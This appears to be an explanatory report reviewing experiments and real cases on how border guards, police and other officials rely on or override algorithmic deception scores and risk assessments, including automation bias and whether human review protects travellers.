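A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a guard thinks a traveller has a 1 per cent chance of lying, misreads a score of 48 as a 48 per cent chance, and settles on 20 per cent. The guard has moved 19 of the 47 points towards the score, a weight of about 0.4. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 3 would have justified moving only to about 3 per cent, a weight of 0.04.

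In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect. It isn't obviously a mistake, because they note that moving halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, and the experts became more accurate overall with the AI's help. A score's influence is a bias only when it is stronger than the score's accuracy warrants. A guard who sees the score before meeting the traveller may be especially exposed to this bias, because he has no first impression of his own to compare it with.

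Some people also believe that the machine has better judgement than they do. In the simulator experiment, students who thought the aid made them more accurate tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match). But on average the students underestimated the aid. They thought 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94, and they still followed about two thirds of the wrong ones. Belief in the machine's authority can therefore be only part of the explanation.

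People also tend to make more of these errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This might give travellers some protection from a tool as weak as a deception score, because guards could notice its wrong red results and learn to doubt them. They might keep trusting green results, though, because wrong clearances rarely come to light. No published border trial has tested this.

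The last explanation is a sense of shared responsibility. Skitka asked the aided students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for parts of the task. Those who agreed more strongly followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). The students answered after the flights, so some may have agreed as a way of explaining their mistakes to themselves.

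In a second simulator experiment, 144 students flew either alone or in pairs. Skitka had considered that a second person might increase vigilance or might lead each to make less effort. Pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference either. Training that described the two errors reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it had no effect on missed events.

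At a border, responsibility can be lost at more than one point. The guard at the booth may assume that the software has already examined the traveller's story, and an officer in secondary inspection may assume that the guard had some reason for the referral besides the software's warning.

### Distrust of algorithms

A guard can also make the opposite mistake and give a useful score too little weight. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when it happens because the advice comes from a machine. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the older terms misuse, for relying too much on automation, and disuse, for relying too little. It argues that any test of reliance has to count both, because someone who rejects every recommendation will catch all the machine's errors but also discard all its correct advice. It also cites an experiment in which an AI's explanations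 made people more willing to accept both its correct and its incorrect recommendations.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured errors in both directions. In 2025 they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, most cadets received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

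On the easier pictures, where people could work out the right answer themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Kahn and colleagues count this as automation bias. Both groups more often rejected correct AI advice, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion.

Both labels are a little hasty. In the practice round, the public identified only 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, little better than chance, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to defer to an extensively tested system, and will then follow it when it is wrong. Some of that 9 per cent may therefore have been sensible reliance. Rejecting correct advice need not show distrust of machines either, since people in both groups changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Many may have preferred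 their own first answer.

The cadets responded to information about the adviser's reliability. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had been through extensive testing, compared with 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The public changed theirs 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of the time. Sensible reliance requires giving more weight to a more reliable adviser, and the cadets did this much better than the public. Their training may be the reason, but they also knew more about AI and were better at the task, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

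### Following the machine when it agrees

Automation bias should be most visible when the score conflicts with a border guard's own judgment, because that is when a biased guard gives up a well-founded view for a weak score. If guards follow the score mainly when it matches their judgment, something other than automation bias explains why they follow it.

*'Just like I thought'* (2023) reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers received recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Officers like these would not obey a machine blindly and might correct some of its errors. But *'Just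 like I thought'* also concludes that even a fair system may do little to correct an officer's own prejudices.

A border guard who already finds a traveller suspicious might take a flag as proof and dismiss a clearance as a malfunction, in which case the score would change only how confident he felt.

Selective adherence is narrower than automation bias and means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the group of the person being judged. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged a teacher using a prediction of the teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

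The experiment could show whether people give more weight to a prediction from a machine than to the same prediction from a human expert. If people overweighted both equally, it would show no difference, even though overweighting the algorithm is automation bias as defined here. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a guard will weigh a deception score correctly. It does suggest that his errors may have less to do with the advice coming from a machine than people often assume.

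In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants. They ran that study shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to the danger. That is plausible, but the study doesn't show how officials behave when discrimination is not in the news.

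Selective adherence would be easy to miss in an agency's figures. Suppose a guard acts on every flag against young men from one country and overrides every flag against business travellers. His override rate might suggest that he uses his own judgement, but the young men would not benefit from it. The score would also make his prejudice look like a technical result.

### Four guards with the same red result

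In a hypothetical example, four guards each see a red result from the deception tool and send the traveller to secondary inspection. In each case, the tool is 75 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of travellers at the crossing are lying. The agency's records would show four identical decisions, but whether any of them shows automation bias depends on how the guard used the score.

Marek's traveller has valid papers and gives sensible answers. The red light is the only reason to suspect him, but Marek decides that he must be lying and orders a full search, which turns up forged residence cards. Only about one flagged traveller in 34 at this crossing is lying, so Marek showed automation bias by treating weak evidence as near proof, even though he turned out to be right. Finding the cards doesn't change what he knew when he decided, though it may well make him trust the next red light even more.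 If he had only asked an extra question because of the flag and found the cards that way, his reliance would have been sensible.

Ilona is under orders to refer everyone with a red result. She does so without forming any view of the score, so her referrals are not evidence that she is biased. The order might be reasonable, since the tool finds about three times as many liars as a random selection of the same size would. But if her managers issued it because they thought the tool was far more accurate than it is, they showed automation bias. Ilona would show it herself if she assumed that the people she referred were liars and wrote that in their files.

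Tamás thinks the red result is nonsense. He has read the traveller's documents, believes her account and would like to let her through, but he refers her because he expects his superiors to blame him if he overrides a flag and turns out to be wrong. He is protecting himself, which is not automation bias because he gives the score no more weight as evidence than it deserves. Zerilli and colleagues found broadly similar cases in their review of research on government, where officials had misgivings about an algorithm but used it anyway.

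It makes sense to exclude Tamás from the definition because he and Marek need different remedies, even though the score decides what happens to the traveller in both cases. Information about the tool's error rate might change Marek's mind, but Tamás already doubts the tool and would keep referring people until overriding it became safer for him. An experiment that records only whether people follow wrong advice would miss this difference and count Tamás as biased.

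Anna has found a discrepancy between a traveller's visa and her letter of invitation, and puts the chance that she is lying at 50 per cent. The red result is independent of the discrepancy and raises the chance to 75 per cent. Anna concludes that the traveller is probably lying and refers her. The discrepancy turns out to be a clerk's typing error, and the traveller was telling the truth. Anna made a mistake, but she did not show automation bias, because she gave the score the weight it deserved. A guard who reasons this way will suspect a truthful person in one out of four such cases.

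## Experiments on people given a machine's judgement of lying

Skitka's students could have checked the gauges, and Kahn's cadets could often recognise the aircraft themselves. Someone judging whether a stranger is lying has much less evidence. Even before a machine gives advice, people tend to judge statements true unless something makes them suspicious, which psychologists call truth bias. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies in which people without special training judged about 57 per cent of statements true. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths and only 47 per cent of the lies.

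According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume honesty because lies are fairly rare. They start to doubt only when something prompts them, such as a contradiction, a hidden motive or a warning from a third party. A flag from a deception tool is a third-party warning. Experiments on how people respond to these flags have mostly used online volunteers and written statements.

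### Accusations with and without a tool

Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues reported the largest of these experiments in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024). They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and offered a £2 bonus if a reader believed the lie. They then trained a language model on most of the statements and tested it on the rest. The model classified 67 per cent of the test statements correctly. It recognised 81 per cent of the lies but also labelled 47 per cent of the true statements as lies.

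Another 2,040 people acted as judges. Each read one statement, called it true or false, and earned 50p for a right answer. They knew that half the statements in the collection were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. One group of 510 decided alone, a second always saw the tool's verdict, and a third could buy it for 5p. A fourth group could ask for the verdict but never received it.

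Judges working alone accused 19 per cent of writers. The rate rose to 30 per cent when all judges saw the machine's verdict and to 32 per cent when they could buy it. Multiplying each accusation rate by the share of accusations that were wrong gives the rate of false accusations. For judges working alone, 59.2 per cent of accusations were wrong, so false accusations made up 11.4 per cent of all judgements (59.2 per cent of 19.2 per cent). The table gives every figure as a share of all judgements.

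| Who decided | Accusations | False accusations | Lies believed | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 19% | 11% | 42% | 46% |
| Judges who always saw the verdict | 30% | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| Judges who could buy the verdict | 32% | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| The tool alone | 64% | 24% | 10% | 67% |

When everyone saw the verdict, accusations rose from 98 to 155, but false accusations rose only from 58 to 61, a much better result for honest writers than expected from the tool's own record. When the verdict was optional, there were 79 false accusations. The difference between 61 and 79 may be chance in groups of this size, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that an optional tool is more dangerous to honest people than a compulsory one.

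Honest writers escaped being judged liars because the judges rejected most of the machine's accusations. Judges who always saw the machine's verdict followed 87 per cent of "truth" verdicts and 40 per cent of "lie" verdicts. But they showed little skill in choosing which verdicts to reject. If they had followed the same share of each kind at random, false accusations would have made up about 13 per cent of all judgements, barely more than the actual 12 per cent.

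How often people follow a verdict is also a poor measure of how much it influences them. Judges working alone believed 81 per cent of the statements and called 19 per cent lies, so most of those who agreed with a "truth" verdict would have believed the writer anyway. The accusation rate was 13 per cent among judges shown a "truth" verdict and 40 per cent among those shown a "lie" verdict. A "lie" verdict therefore doubled the accusation rate, even though most judges who saw one rejected it.

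### Judges who asked for the verdict

About 31 per cent of the judges who could buy the machine's verdict did so. These buyers followed 94 per cent of "truth" verdicts and 85 per cent of "lie" verdicts, though the 85 per cent figure comes from only about 106 people.

The fourth group was there to test whether people who asked for a verdict were simply keener to accuse. Members of that group who asked for a verdict and didn't get one accused 28 per cent of writers, compared with 21 per cent among those who hadn't asked. That difference could be chance, and it is far too small to explain the 85 per cent.

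Asking and paying for a verdict may commit people to using it, or the people who ask may be those who would have followed it anyway. The figures closely fit the second explanation. Suppose that 31 per cent of the group that always saw the verdict would have asked for it, and that they followed "lie" verdicts 85 per cent of the time, while everyone else ignored the tool and accused at the usual rate of about 20 per cent. The group would then have accused about 40 per cent of the writers whom the tool called liars, which matches the observed rate. Von Schenk and colleagues make a similar calculation for accusations overall and conclude that people who wouldn't have asked for the verdict disregarded it.

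If that is right, few judges were close to the average of 40 per cent, because about a third nearly always obeyed the tool and the rest ignored it. Two travellers with the same red light could then be treated very differently depending on which officer they reached. The calculation doesn't prove this split, because nobody observed the same person both with and without a choice. Von Schenk and colleagues also note that a free tool might attract more users who follow it less closely.

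Judges were more likely to ask for the tool's judgement when they thought it was better than the average person or than themselves, or that it rarely made false accusations. How guilty they expected to feel about a false accusation made no difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that people consult a lie detector mainly to have something to blame, although people may not predict their own guilt very well.

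### Overruling the tool

For an earlier experiment, reported in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 statements about people's plans for the coming week. The liars had each presented a stranger's plan as their own. A program that measured the kinds of words in each statement correctly classified 69 per cent of the statements it had not been trained on.

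Then 586 judges rated statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). The slider started at 50 for one group and at the tool's score for two others. One of those two groups could change the score freely, and the other could change it by at most ten points. The researchers averaged about three ratings for each statement.

| Who decided | Lies caught | Truths recognised | Correct overall |
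|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 24% | 78% | 50% |
| Judges free to overrule the tool | 25% | 76% | 51% |
| Judges limited to ten points | 60% | 74% | 67% |
| The tool alone | 76% | 60% | 69% |

The first two rows are almost identical. Judges who could overrule the tool did about as well as if they had never seen its score, and their changes removed all of its advantage over guessing. They moved most ratings towards "truthful", and moved them further for lies than for truths. Averaging several ratings probably exaggerates this tendency, because it cancels out individual differences.

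The ten-point limit preserved most of the tool's accuracy, but the judges did not improve on it. They caught fewer lies and wrongly flagged fewer truths, much as raising the tool's threshold would have done. Even on the 180 statements that were hardest for the tool, those scored between 40 and 60, judges with full freedom were right 55 per cent of the time and the tool 62 per cent.

Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that people would notice things a program misses, such as a claim to be planning a trip on the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station. But a stranger's plans for next week rarely contain a mistake so easy to catch. A border guard can also check a traveller's story against a ticket, a hotel booking and a stamped passport, so people can probably add more at a border than they could in the experiment.

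In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do better when they know how accurate the tool is. They told some participants that a fictitious tool was 54 per cent accurate and others that it was 89 per cent accurate, and made its verdicts right about that often. The 373 participants each judged ten statements about events such as an operation or a car accident. The tool's verdicts ran from −50 for a certain lie to +50 for a certain truth, and participants answered on the same scale.

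On average, participants' answers were 19 points closer to the truthful end than the tool's "lie" verdicts, but only 5 points closer to the deceptive end than its "truth" verdicts. The more confident an accusation was, the further their answers were from it. This last result is partly due to how the researchers measured resistance. A person who ignored the tool and always answered +10 would be 15 points from a hesitant verdict of −5 and 55 points from a confident −45.

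The accuracy results don't have this problem. With the better tool, participants rated a randomly chosen lie as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth about 76 per cent of the time. The tool's own ratings did so 90 per cent of the time. With the weak tool, the figures were 57 per cent for participants and 54 per cent for the tool, a difference that may be due to chance. Participants were therefore less accurate than the better tool even though they knew it was right nine times in ten. Participants who thought they were better than the tool moved further from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34).

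Participants earned nothing extra for being right, which may have made them careless. The researchers also excluded 120 people, nearly all for failing attention checks. When they included these people in the analysis, they no longer found clear evidence that the effect of confidence on accusations depended on the tool's accuracy.

### Seeing the flag first

In all these experiments, the verdict appeared with the statement or after it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, tested whether the order matters. They used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants talk for about twenty seconds, then secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize averaging more than £13,000. If one steals and the other splits, the one who steals takes everything. Contestants almost always promise to split, but 46 per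 cent then steal.

A model that used faces, voices, words and some background facts predicted 66 per cent of the choices correctly, compared with 53.5 per cent for people. Two of its most useful inputs were the contestant's age and the size of the prize, so its accuracy came partly from learning which contestants tend to steal, not purely from detecting deceit. A border tool that worked this way would partly be profiling travellers.

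In the main experiment, 597 people watched twenty clips and estimated each contestant's chance of stealing. For two of the groups, four clips carried a flag showing that the model had predicted a very high or very low chance. Three in four flags were right, but viewers didn't know this.

| When viewers saw the flag | Estimate for "low" clips | Estimate for "high" clips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 44% | 6 points |
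| After the clip | 36% | 53% | 16 points |
| Before the clip | 27% | 65% | 38 points |

Both groups that saw flags had the same information and thought the flags were right about 60 per cent of the time, so seeing the flag first didn't make people trust the model more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that it led them to look for whatever fitted the flag. Afterwards, 71 per cent of those who had seen flags first said they had relied on them at least in part, compared with 35 per cent of those who had seen them later. The two groups spent about the same time on each clip, so laziness probably doesn't explain the difference.

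The likelihood ratio shows whether either group gave the flags too much weight. For the "high" clips, the early flag changed the average estimate about as much as evidence with a ratio of 2.4 would, and the late flag about as much as evidence with a ratio of 1.4. A tool that is right 75 per cent of the time about both liars and truth-tellers has a ratio of 3, so even the early flag had slightly less influence than its accuracy justified. Viewers who saw the early flag went from 41 to 61 per cent correct on the "high" clips. But if the same flags had come from a tool that was right 60 per cent of the time, with a ratio of 1.5, the early flag would have had too much influence and the late one about the right amount.

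That second case is closer to conditions at the border, since tools tested on unfamiliar recordings are often only about 60 per cent accurate. A guard who scanned an iBorderCtrl traveller's QR code at the start of their meeting would also have been in the same position as the viewers who saw the flag first.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also sorted thirteen earlier studies by when people received advice. The advice influenced people in all nine studies where they received it before forming a view, and had little or no effect in the four where they received it afterwards. This is suggestive at most, because the studies differ in much besides timing, and their participants range from radiologists and insurance customers to judges and restaurant inspectors.

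### When users don't know how good the tool is

Advice can still do damage when it comes after people have made their own judgement. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave 545 people transcripts from an American television show in which three contestants claim the same identity and only one tells the truth. Participants guessed who was genuine, then saw an AI system's guess and could switch to it. The researchers selected from GPT-4's guesses to create advisers that were right 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

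Participants who didn't know the adviser's accuracy switched to its answer for 22, 24 and 25 per cent of transcripts respectively, so they relied on the worst adviser about as much as on the best. They typically expected their adviser to be right 60 per cent of the time, whichever one they had. Compared with having no help, the best adviser raised their accuracy by about ten points and the worst lowered it by five.

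When the researchers disclosed the advisers' accuracy, switching fell to 14 per cent for the worst adviser and 17 per cent for the middle one, but hardly changed for the best one. Overall, the worst adviser no longer measurably reduced people's accuracy, although some people still switched to its judgement knowing that it did worse than a random guess.

Disclosure worked here because the researchers knew the machine's true accuracy on the transcripts that people were judging. If a border agency told its guards "75 per cent" based on iBorderCtrl's laboratory test, that figure might not hold at the crossing. The volunteers' expectation of 60 per cent is also concerning, because it suggests that people given no information will assume a deception tool works reasonably well.

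### Law enforcement professionals

Much less evidence comes from people who question suspects for a living. Jensen, Lowry and colleagues (2010), in *Technology dominance in complex decision making*, gave students and law enforcement professionals a decision aid for judging recorded interviews in which the lies had high stakes. Both groups became more accurate with the aid. The students relied on it more, but both groups often discounted its recommendations. When a recommendation contradicted their own judgement, the professionals often didn't look at the aid's explanation.

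Rejecting the aid's advice was not necessarily a mistake, since an experienced officer may have good reasons to disagree. Skipping the explanation is harder to defend, because an officer who hasn't read it cannot know whether the aid detected something he missed. Both groups still improved, so they can't have ignored the aid as completely as Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges did theirs.

Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues (2013), in *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?*, consider whether experts feel threatened when a system contradicts them and so defend their own view. Overconfidence might produce the same behaviour, as it seems to have done among the online volunteers who rated themselves above the tool.

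In a follow-up study, *Effects of Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-Aided Credibility Assessment* (Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins, 2011), users entered their own observations of the person being assessed into the aid. They then accepted its recommendations more readily, but neither the recommendations nor the users' own judgements became more accurate. A guard who entered "nervous" into such a system might get a score that reflects his own impression and mistake it for a second opinion.

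Recent work with officers is scarce. A study of a predictive policing tool, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), used twelve retired Dutch police officers as its experts, partly because serving officers hesitated to take part during the debate over the EU's new AI Act. The study offers little guidance on how a border guard would treat a deception score, because its officers were few and retired and its tool predicted crime.

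### Why the results seem to disagree

In one experiment, people made far more accusations of lying when they had a tool, while in two others, people dismissed the tool's accusations. Truth bias explains much of this. People start out believing almost everyone, so they can accept a "truth" verdict without changing their minds, but to accept a "lie" verdict they must abandon their first assumption and call a stranger a liar. Most people reject "lie" verdicts, but so few accuse anyone without help that the number of accusations can double even when only a minority follow the tool.

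Timing explains some of the rest, because people who read a statement before seeing the verdict already have an opinion to defend, unlike those who see the verdict first. The television clips also removed one source of reluctance, because predicting that a contestant would steal did the contestant no harm. People who ask for a verdict mostly follow it. This may be because asking makes them more inclined to follow it, or because people who already trust such tools are more likely to ask.

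None of this explains why von Schenk's judges responded to the tool when it was compulsory and Kleinberg and Verschuere's did not. The two experiments used similar statements and tools of similar accuracy, and in both, judges could read the statement along with the verdict. One difference is that von Schenk's judges saw only a label, "true" or "false", while Kleinberg and Verschuere's saw a score. More than half of those scores lay between 40 and 60, near the middle of the scale. A judge could reasonably disregard a 56 but would have found the label "false" harder to dismiss, even if the tool had been no more certain.

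Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Loconte's participants resisted even the tool's high-confidence accusations, which is some evidence against it. If the explanation is right, a red light would influence guards more than the weak score behind it deserves. iBorderCtrl's question labels would have had the same effect, since they did not show how high the score was.

### From online judges to border guards

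In most of these experiments, about half the people were lying. At a crossing where one traveller in 100 is lying, assuming that everyone is honest is right 99 per cent of the time, so the truth bias that looked like a serious weakness in the laboratory is mostly reasonable there.

Suppose Kleinberg and Verschuere's tool and judges assessed 10,000 travellers, 100 of whom were lying, with the same error rates as in the experiment. The tool alone would catch 76 liars and flag 3,960 honest people. Judges free to overrule it would catch 25 liars and flag 2,376 honest people. The judges would classify 75 per cent of travellers correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the tool. Human intervention, which sharply reduced accuracy in the experiment, would therefore seem to improve it at the border.

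The judges' flags would be no better than chance, since picking 2,401 travellers at random would also catch about 24 liars. The apparent improvement, that more honest people would pass, would come only from flagging fewer people. Real guards would presumably flag far fewer than the judges, since they know that most travellers have nothing to hide. None of these experiments used so low a proportion of liars, so it is unknown how guards would then respond to a red light.

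Training might instead make guards more suspicious. Their job is to look for deception, and a border post has many of the prompts that make people suspicious, according to truth-default theory. A guard who already doubts a traveller needn't overcome any reluctance to accept a flag. He may resist clearances, just as the Dutch police officers trusted recommendations only when these matched their own intuition. His suspicion wouldn't necessarily make him better at detecting lies, and it could remove the reluctance that protected honest writers from von Schenk's tool.

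Sending someone to secondary inspection is also much easier than accusing them. The guard can call it a routine check, and he usually loses nothing if the traveller is honest. Von Schenk's judges had only two possible answers and knew that an accusation could cost the writer money. A guard can take many steps short of an accusation, so he might act on a weak flag that he would not believe if he had to call the traveller a liar.

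Volunteers in these experiments judged between one and twenty cases, while a guard may see hundreds of travellers in a shift. Long experience could teach guards how little a flag means, if they learned how each case turned out. But feedback alone may not make them better at recognising liars. In another part of their research, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy told 159 people after every guess what the contestant had done, and these people did no better than those who never found out. A guard with years at the same crossing may learn more than people do from twenty clips, but he may equally get into the habit of looking at the colour before the traveller.

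### Clearances and flags

The tool's "lie" and "truth" verdicts were similarly persuasive, although judges followed 40 per cent of the "lie" verdicts and 87 per cent of the "truth" verdicts. The starting accusation rate was 19 per cent, so accusations could rise by up to 81 points but fall by only 19. A "lie" verdict raised them by 21 points, about 26 per cent of the possible increase, and a "truth" verdict lowered them by 6 points, about 32 per cent of the possible decrease. This comparison assumes that judges working alone would have accused equally often whichever verdict the tool gave. There was also no sign in the television experiment that clearances persuade people more. Flags shown first raised the estimated chance of stealing by 21 points for "high" clips and lowered it by 11 points for "low" ones.

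At a border, though, a guard who believes a clearance will seldom be wrong. If one traveller in 100 lies and the tool is 75 per cent accurate, 99.7 per cent of those it clears are truthful. The danger is that the guard may stop making other checks once the tool has cleared someone. The volunteers in these experiments had no passports to read or hotels to ring, so the results cannot show whether a clearance makes people less careful. Skitka's flight simulator experiment came closer to testing this, because the students had gauges to check. Those with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than those without one.

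Over-reliance is probably more serious for clearances than for flags, even if people believe both equally, because trusting a flag too much usually adds a check, while trusting a clearance too much removes one. Out of 100 liars, a tool that flags 75 per cent of liars clears 25. If documents alone would have exposed four in ten of those 25, a guard who stopped reading the papers of cleared travellers would let through ten liars he would otherwise have caught.

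## Whether a human decision-maker protects the traveller

Border guards can be the safeguard that developers describe only if they have evidence about the traveller that doesn't come from the score. They must be able to tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones, and they need the time and authority to act on their own judgement. They must also check travellers whom the system clears, because otherwise they can correct its errors only when it wrongly flags someone.

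Moderate weaknesses at each stage can together leave most wrong flags uncorrected. Suppose guards have independent evidence in half of all wrong flags, recognise the mistake in 60 per cent of those cases, and feel free to act on 70 per cent of the mistakes they recognise. They then correct 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 per cent, of wrong flags. These figures are invented, because nobody has published real ones for deception scores at a border. But officials have reviewed other kinds of automated output for years, and their record shows how far the argument holds.

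### Evidence that doesn't come from the score

The most encouraging figures concern air passengers. EU countries collect booking data from airlines and automatically compare it with watch lists and with rules that describe suspicious travel, such as a last-minute ticket bought with cash. A person must review every match before the police or customs receive it. According to a review by the European Commission (2020), the automated comparison flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019, and staff passed on 0.11 per cent of all passengers after checking. In 2018, the figures were 0.25 and 0.04 per cent.

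For every 100,000 passengers in 2019, the software produced about 590 matches and reviewers discarded 480 of them (81 per cent). In 2018 they discarded 84 per cent. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* puts the share of people wrongly identified at five in six, and notes that the court still accepted the analysis because of the manual review.

These reviewers clearly do more than approve the computer's matches, and they have other information to check them against. A typical false match is a passenger who has the same name as somebody on a watch list, and the other details in the two records will often show whether they are the same person. Matches with a rule about suspicious travel are harder to disprove, and the Commission does not count them separately. Its figures also don't show whether the reviewers discarded the right matches. In some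 countries, the police and other authorities tell the reviewers little about what became of the matches they passed on.

Austrian figures from early 2019, which EDRi also published, show why a high rejection rate is weak evidence of careful work. The Austrian unit received about 490 hits a day and confirmed 51 matches in roughly three months, which is fewer than one in 700 hits. A reviewer who rejected every hit unread would have agreed with the final result more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

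A guard with a deception score often has no record to check it against. He can open a suitcase if a traveller's answer about its contents scores as deceptive, but he can't look up whether she intends to go home after two weeks. A return ticket is some evidence, but a person who plans to overstay can buy one. The guard can therefore correct the score most easily on questions he could have settled without it.

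Officials don't always check the evidence available to them. A Washington Post investigation, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, found that police in the United States had wrongly arrested at least eight people after facial recognition matches. Officers could probably have ruled out most of them by checking alibis, comparing tattoos or, in one case, following up DNA and fingerprints. Biometric Update reports that 15 of the 23 police departments with detailed records had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Another 17 departments had recorded too little to tell. These figures count departments, not arrests, so they don't show how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest.

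Kimberlee Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, according to OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026). The ACLU of Georgia says detectives never tried to check whether she could have been in Maryland at the time, although she had social media posts tagged with locations in Oklahoma. A bank investigator told police in one county that facial recognition had identified her. He told two other counties only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the earlier case, so they had no way of knowing that the identification came from software. Officers at a border could likewise be unaware that software had flagged a traveller if the guard who sent the traveller to secondary inspection wrote only "suspicious answers".

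Evidence gathered after a match can also repeat the original mistake. In a Florida case described by Biometric Update, police showed a photograph of a wrongly matched man to two witnesses, and both picked him out. The software had chosen him because he looked like the man in the recording, and the witnesses may have chosen him for the same reason, so their identifications may not have been independent confirmation. Similarly, when a guard questions a flagged traveller and finds her nervous, being stopped may have caused her nervousness.

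In other systems, the score determines how much evidence an official collects. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) explains that the level determined how closely officials then examined each application. The Home Office defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them".

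That defence does not account for the extra refusals that closer examination itself produces. Imagine two groups of 1,000 applicants, one rated high-risk and the other low-risk, each including 50 people who have made a serious false statement. If a close examination exposes 80 per cent of these statements and a quick one exposes 20 per cent, officials will refuse 40 people in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group. The high-risk group will appear four times as dishonest, although the two groups are equally dishonest. The Home Office stopped using the tool before a court could hear a challenge to it, and the tool's full details remain unknown, so outsiders cannot say how strong this effect was.

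### Recognising a bad score

Officials with other evidence must still work out which outputs that evidence contradicts. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and under some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. Von Schenk's judges, who saw a lie detector's verdicts, also had little skill at choosing which to reject.

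The results from real agencies are mixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two examples. In the London police's trials of live facial recognition, officers overestimated how credible the matches were. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when a technical fault gave some families the wrong risk score. They were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones.

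The Allegheny staff could read the county's information about a family and notice when the risk score did not match it. A guard cannot check iBorderCtrl's score against the 38 values that its network took from each second of video. He can judge whether the traveller's story is plausible, but he cannot tell whether a lie, poor lighting or an unusual way of blinking produced the score.

Officials may also not know that somebody has changed the tool. US immigration officers have used a risk assessment since 2013 to help decide whom to detain. According to researchers cited by Chatham House, a British policy institute, successive administrations adjusted the assessment to suit their policies, until it could no longer recommend release. Once a tool recommends detention for everybody, its recommendation contains no information about the person, but an officer who didn't know about the change could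 still take it as a finding about the detainee.

### Time and authority to disagree

A formal right to overrule an algorithm can achieve little, as Poland's job centres show. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. It used 24 questions, 16 of which a caseworker answered after talking to the person. The caseworker could then accept the profile or change it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, report that staff changed fewer than 4 per cent of profiles. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* give a figure of just under 1 per cent.

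In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted changes. Yet *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that even staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to overrule it. AlgorithmWatch attributes this mostly to lack of time, and partly to fear of trouble with supervisors. The rules also favoured agreement, because caseworkers had to justify a decision only when they departed from the computer's advice.

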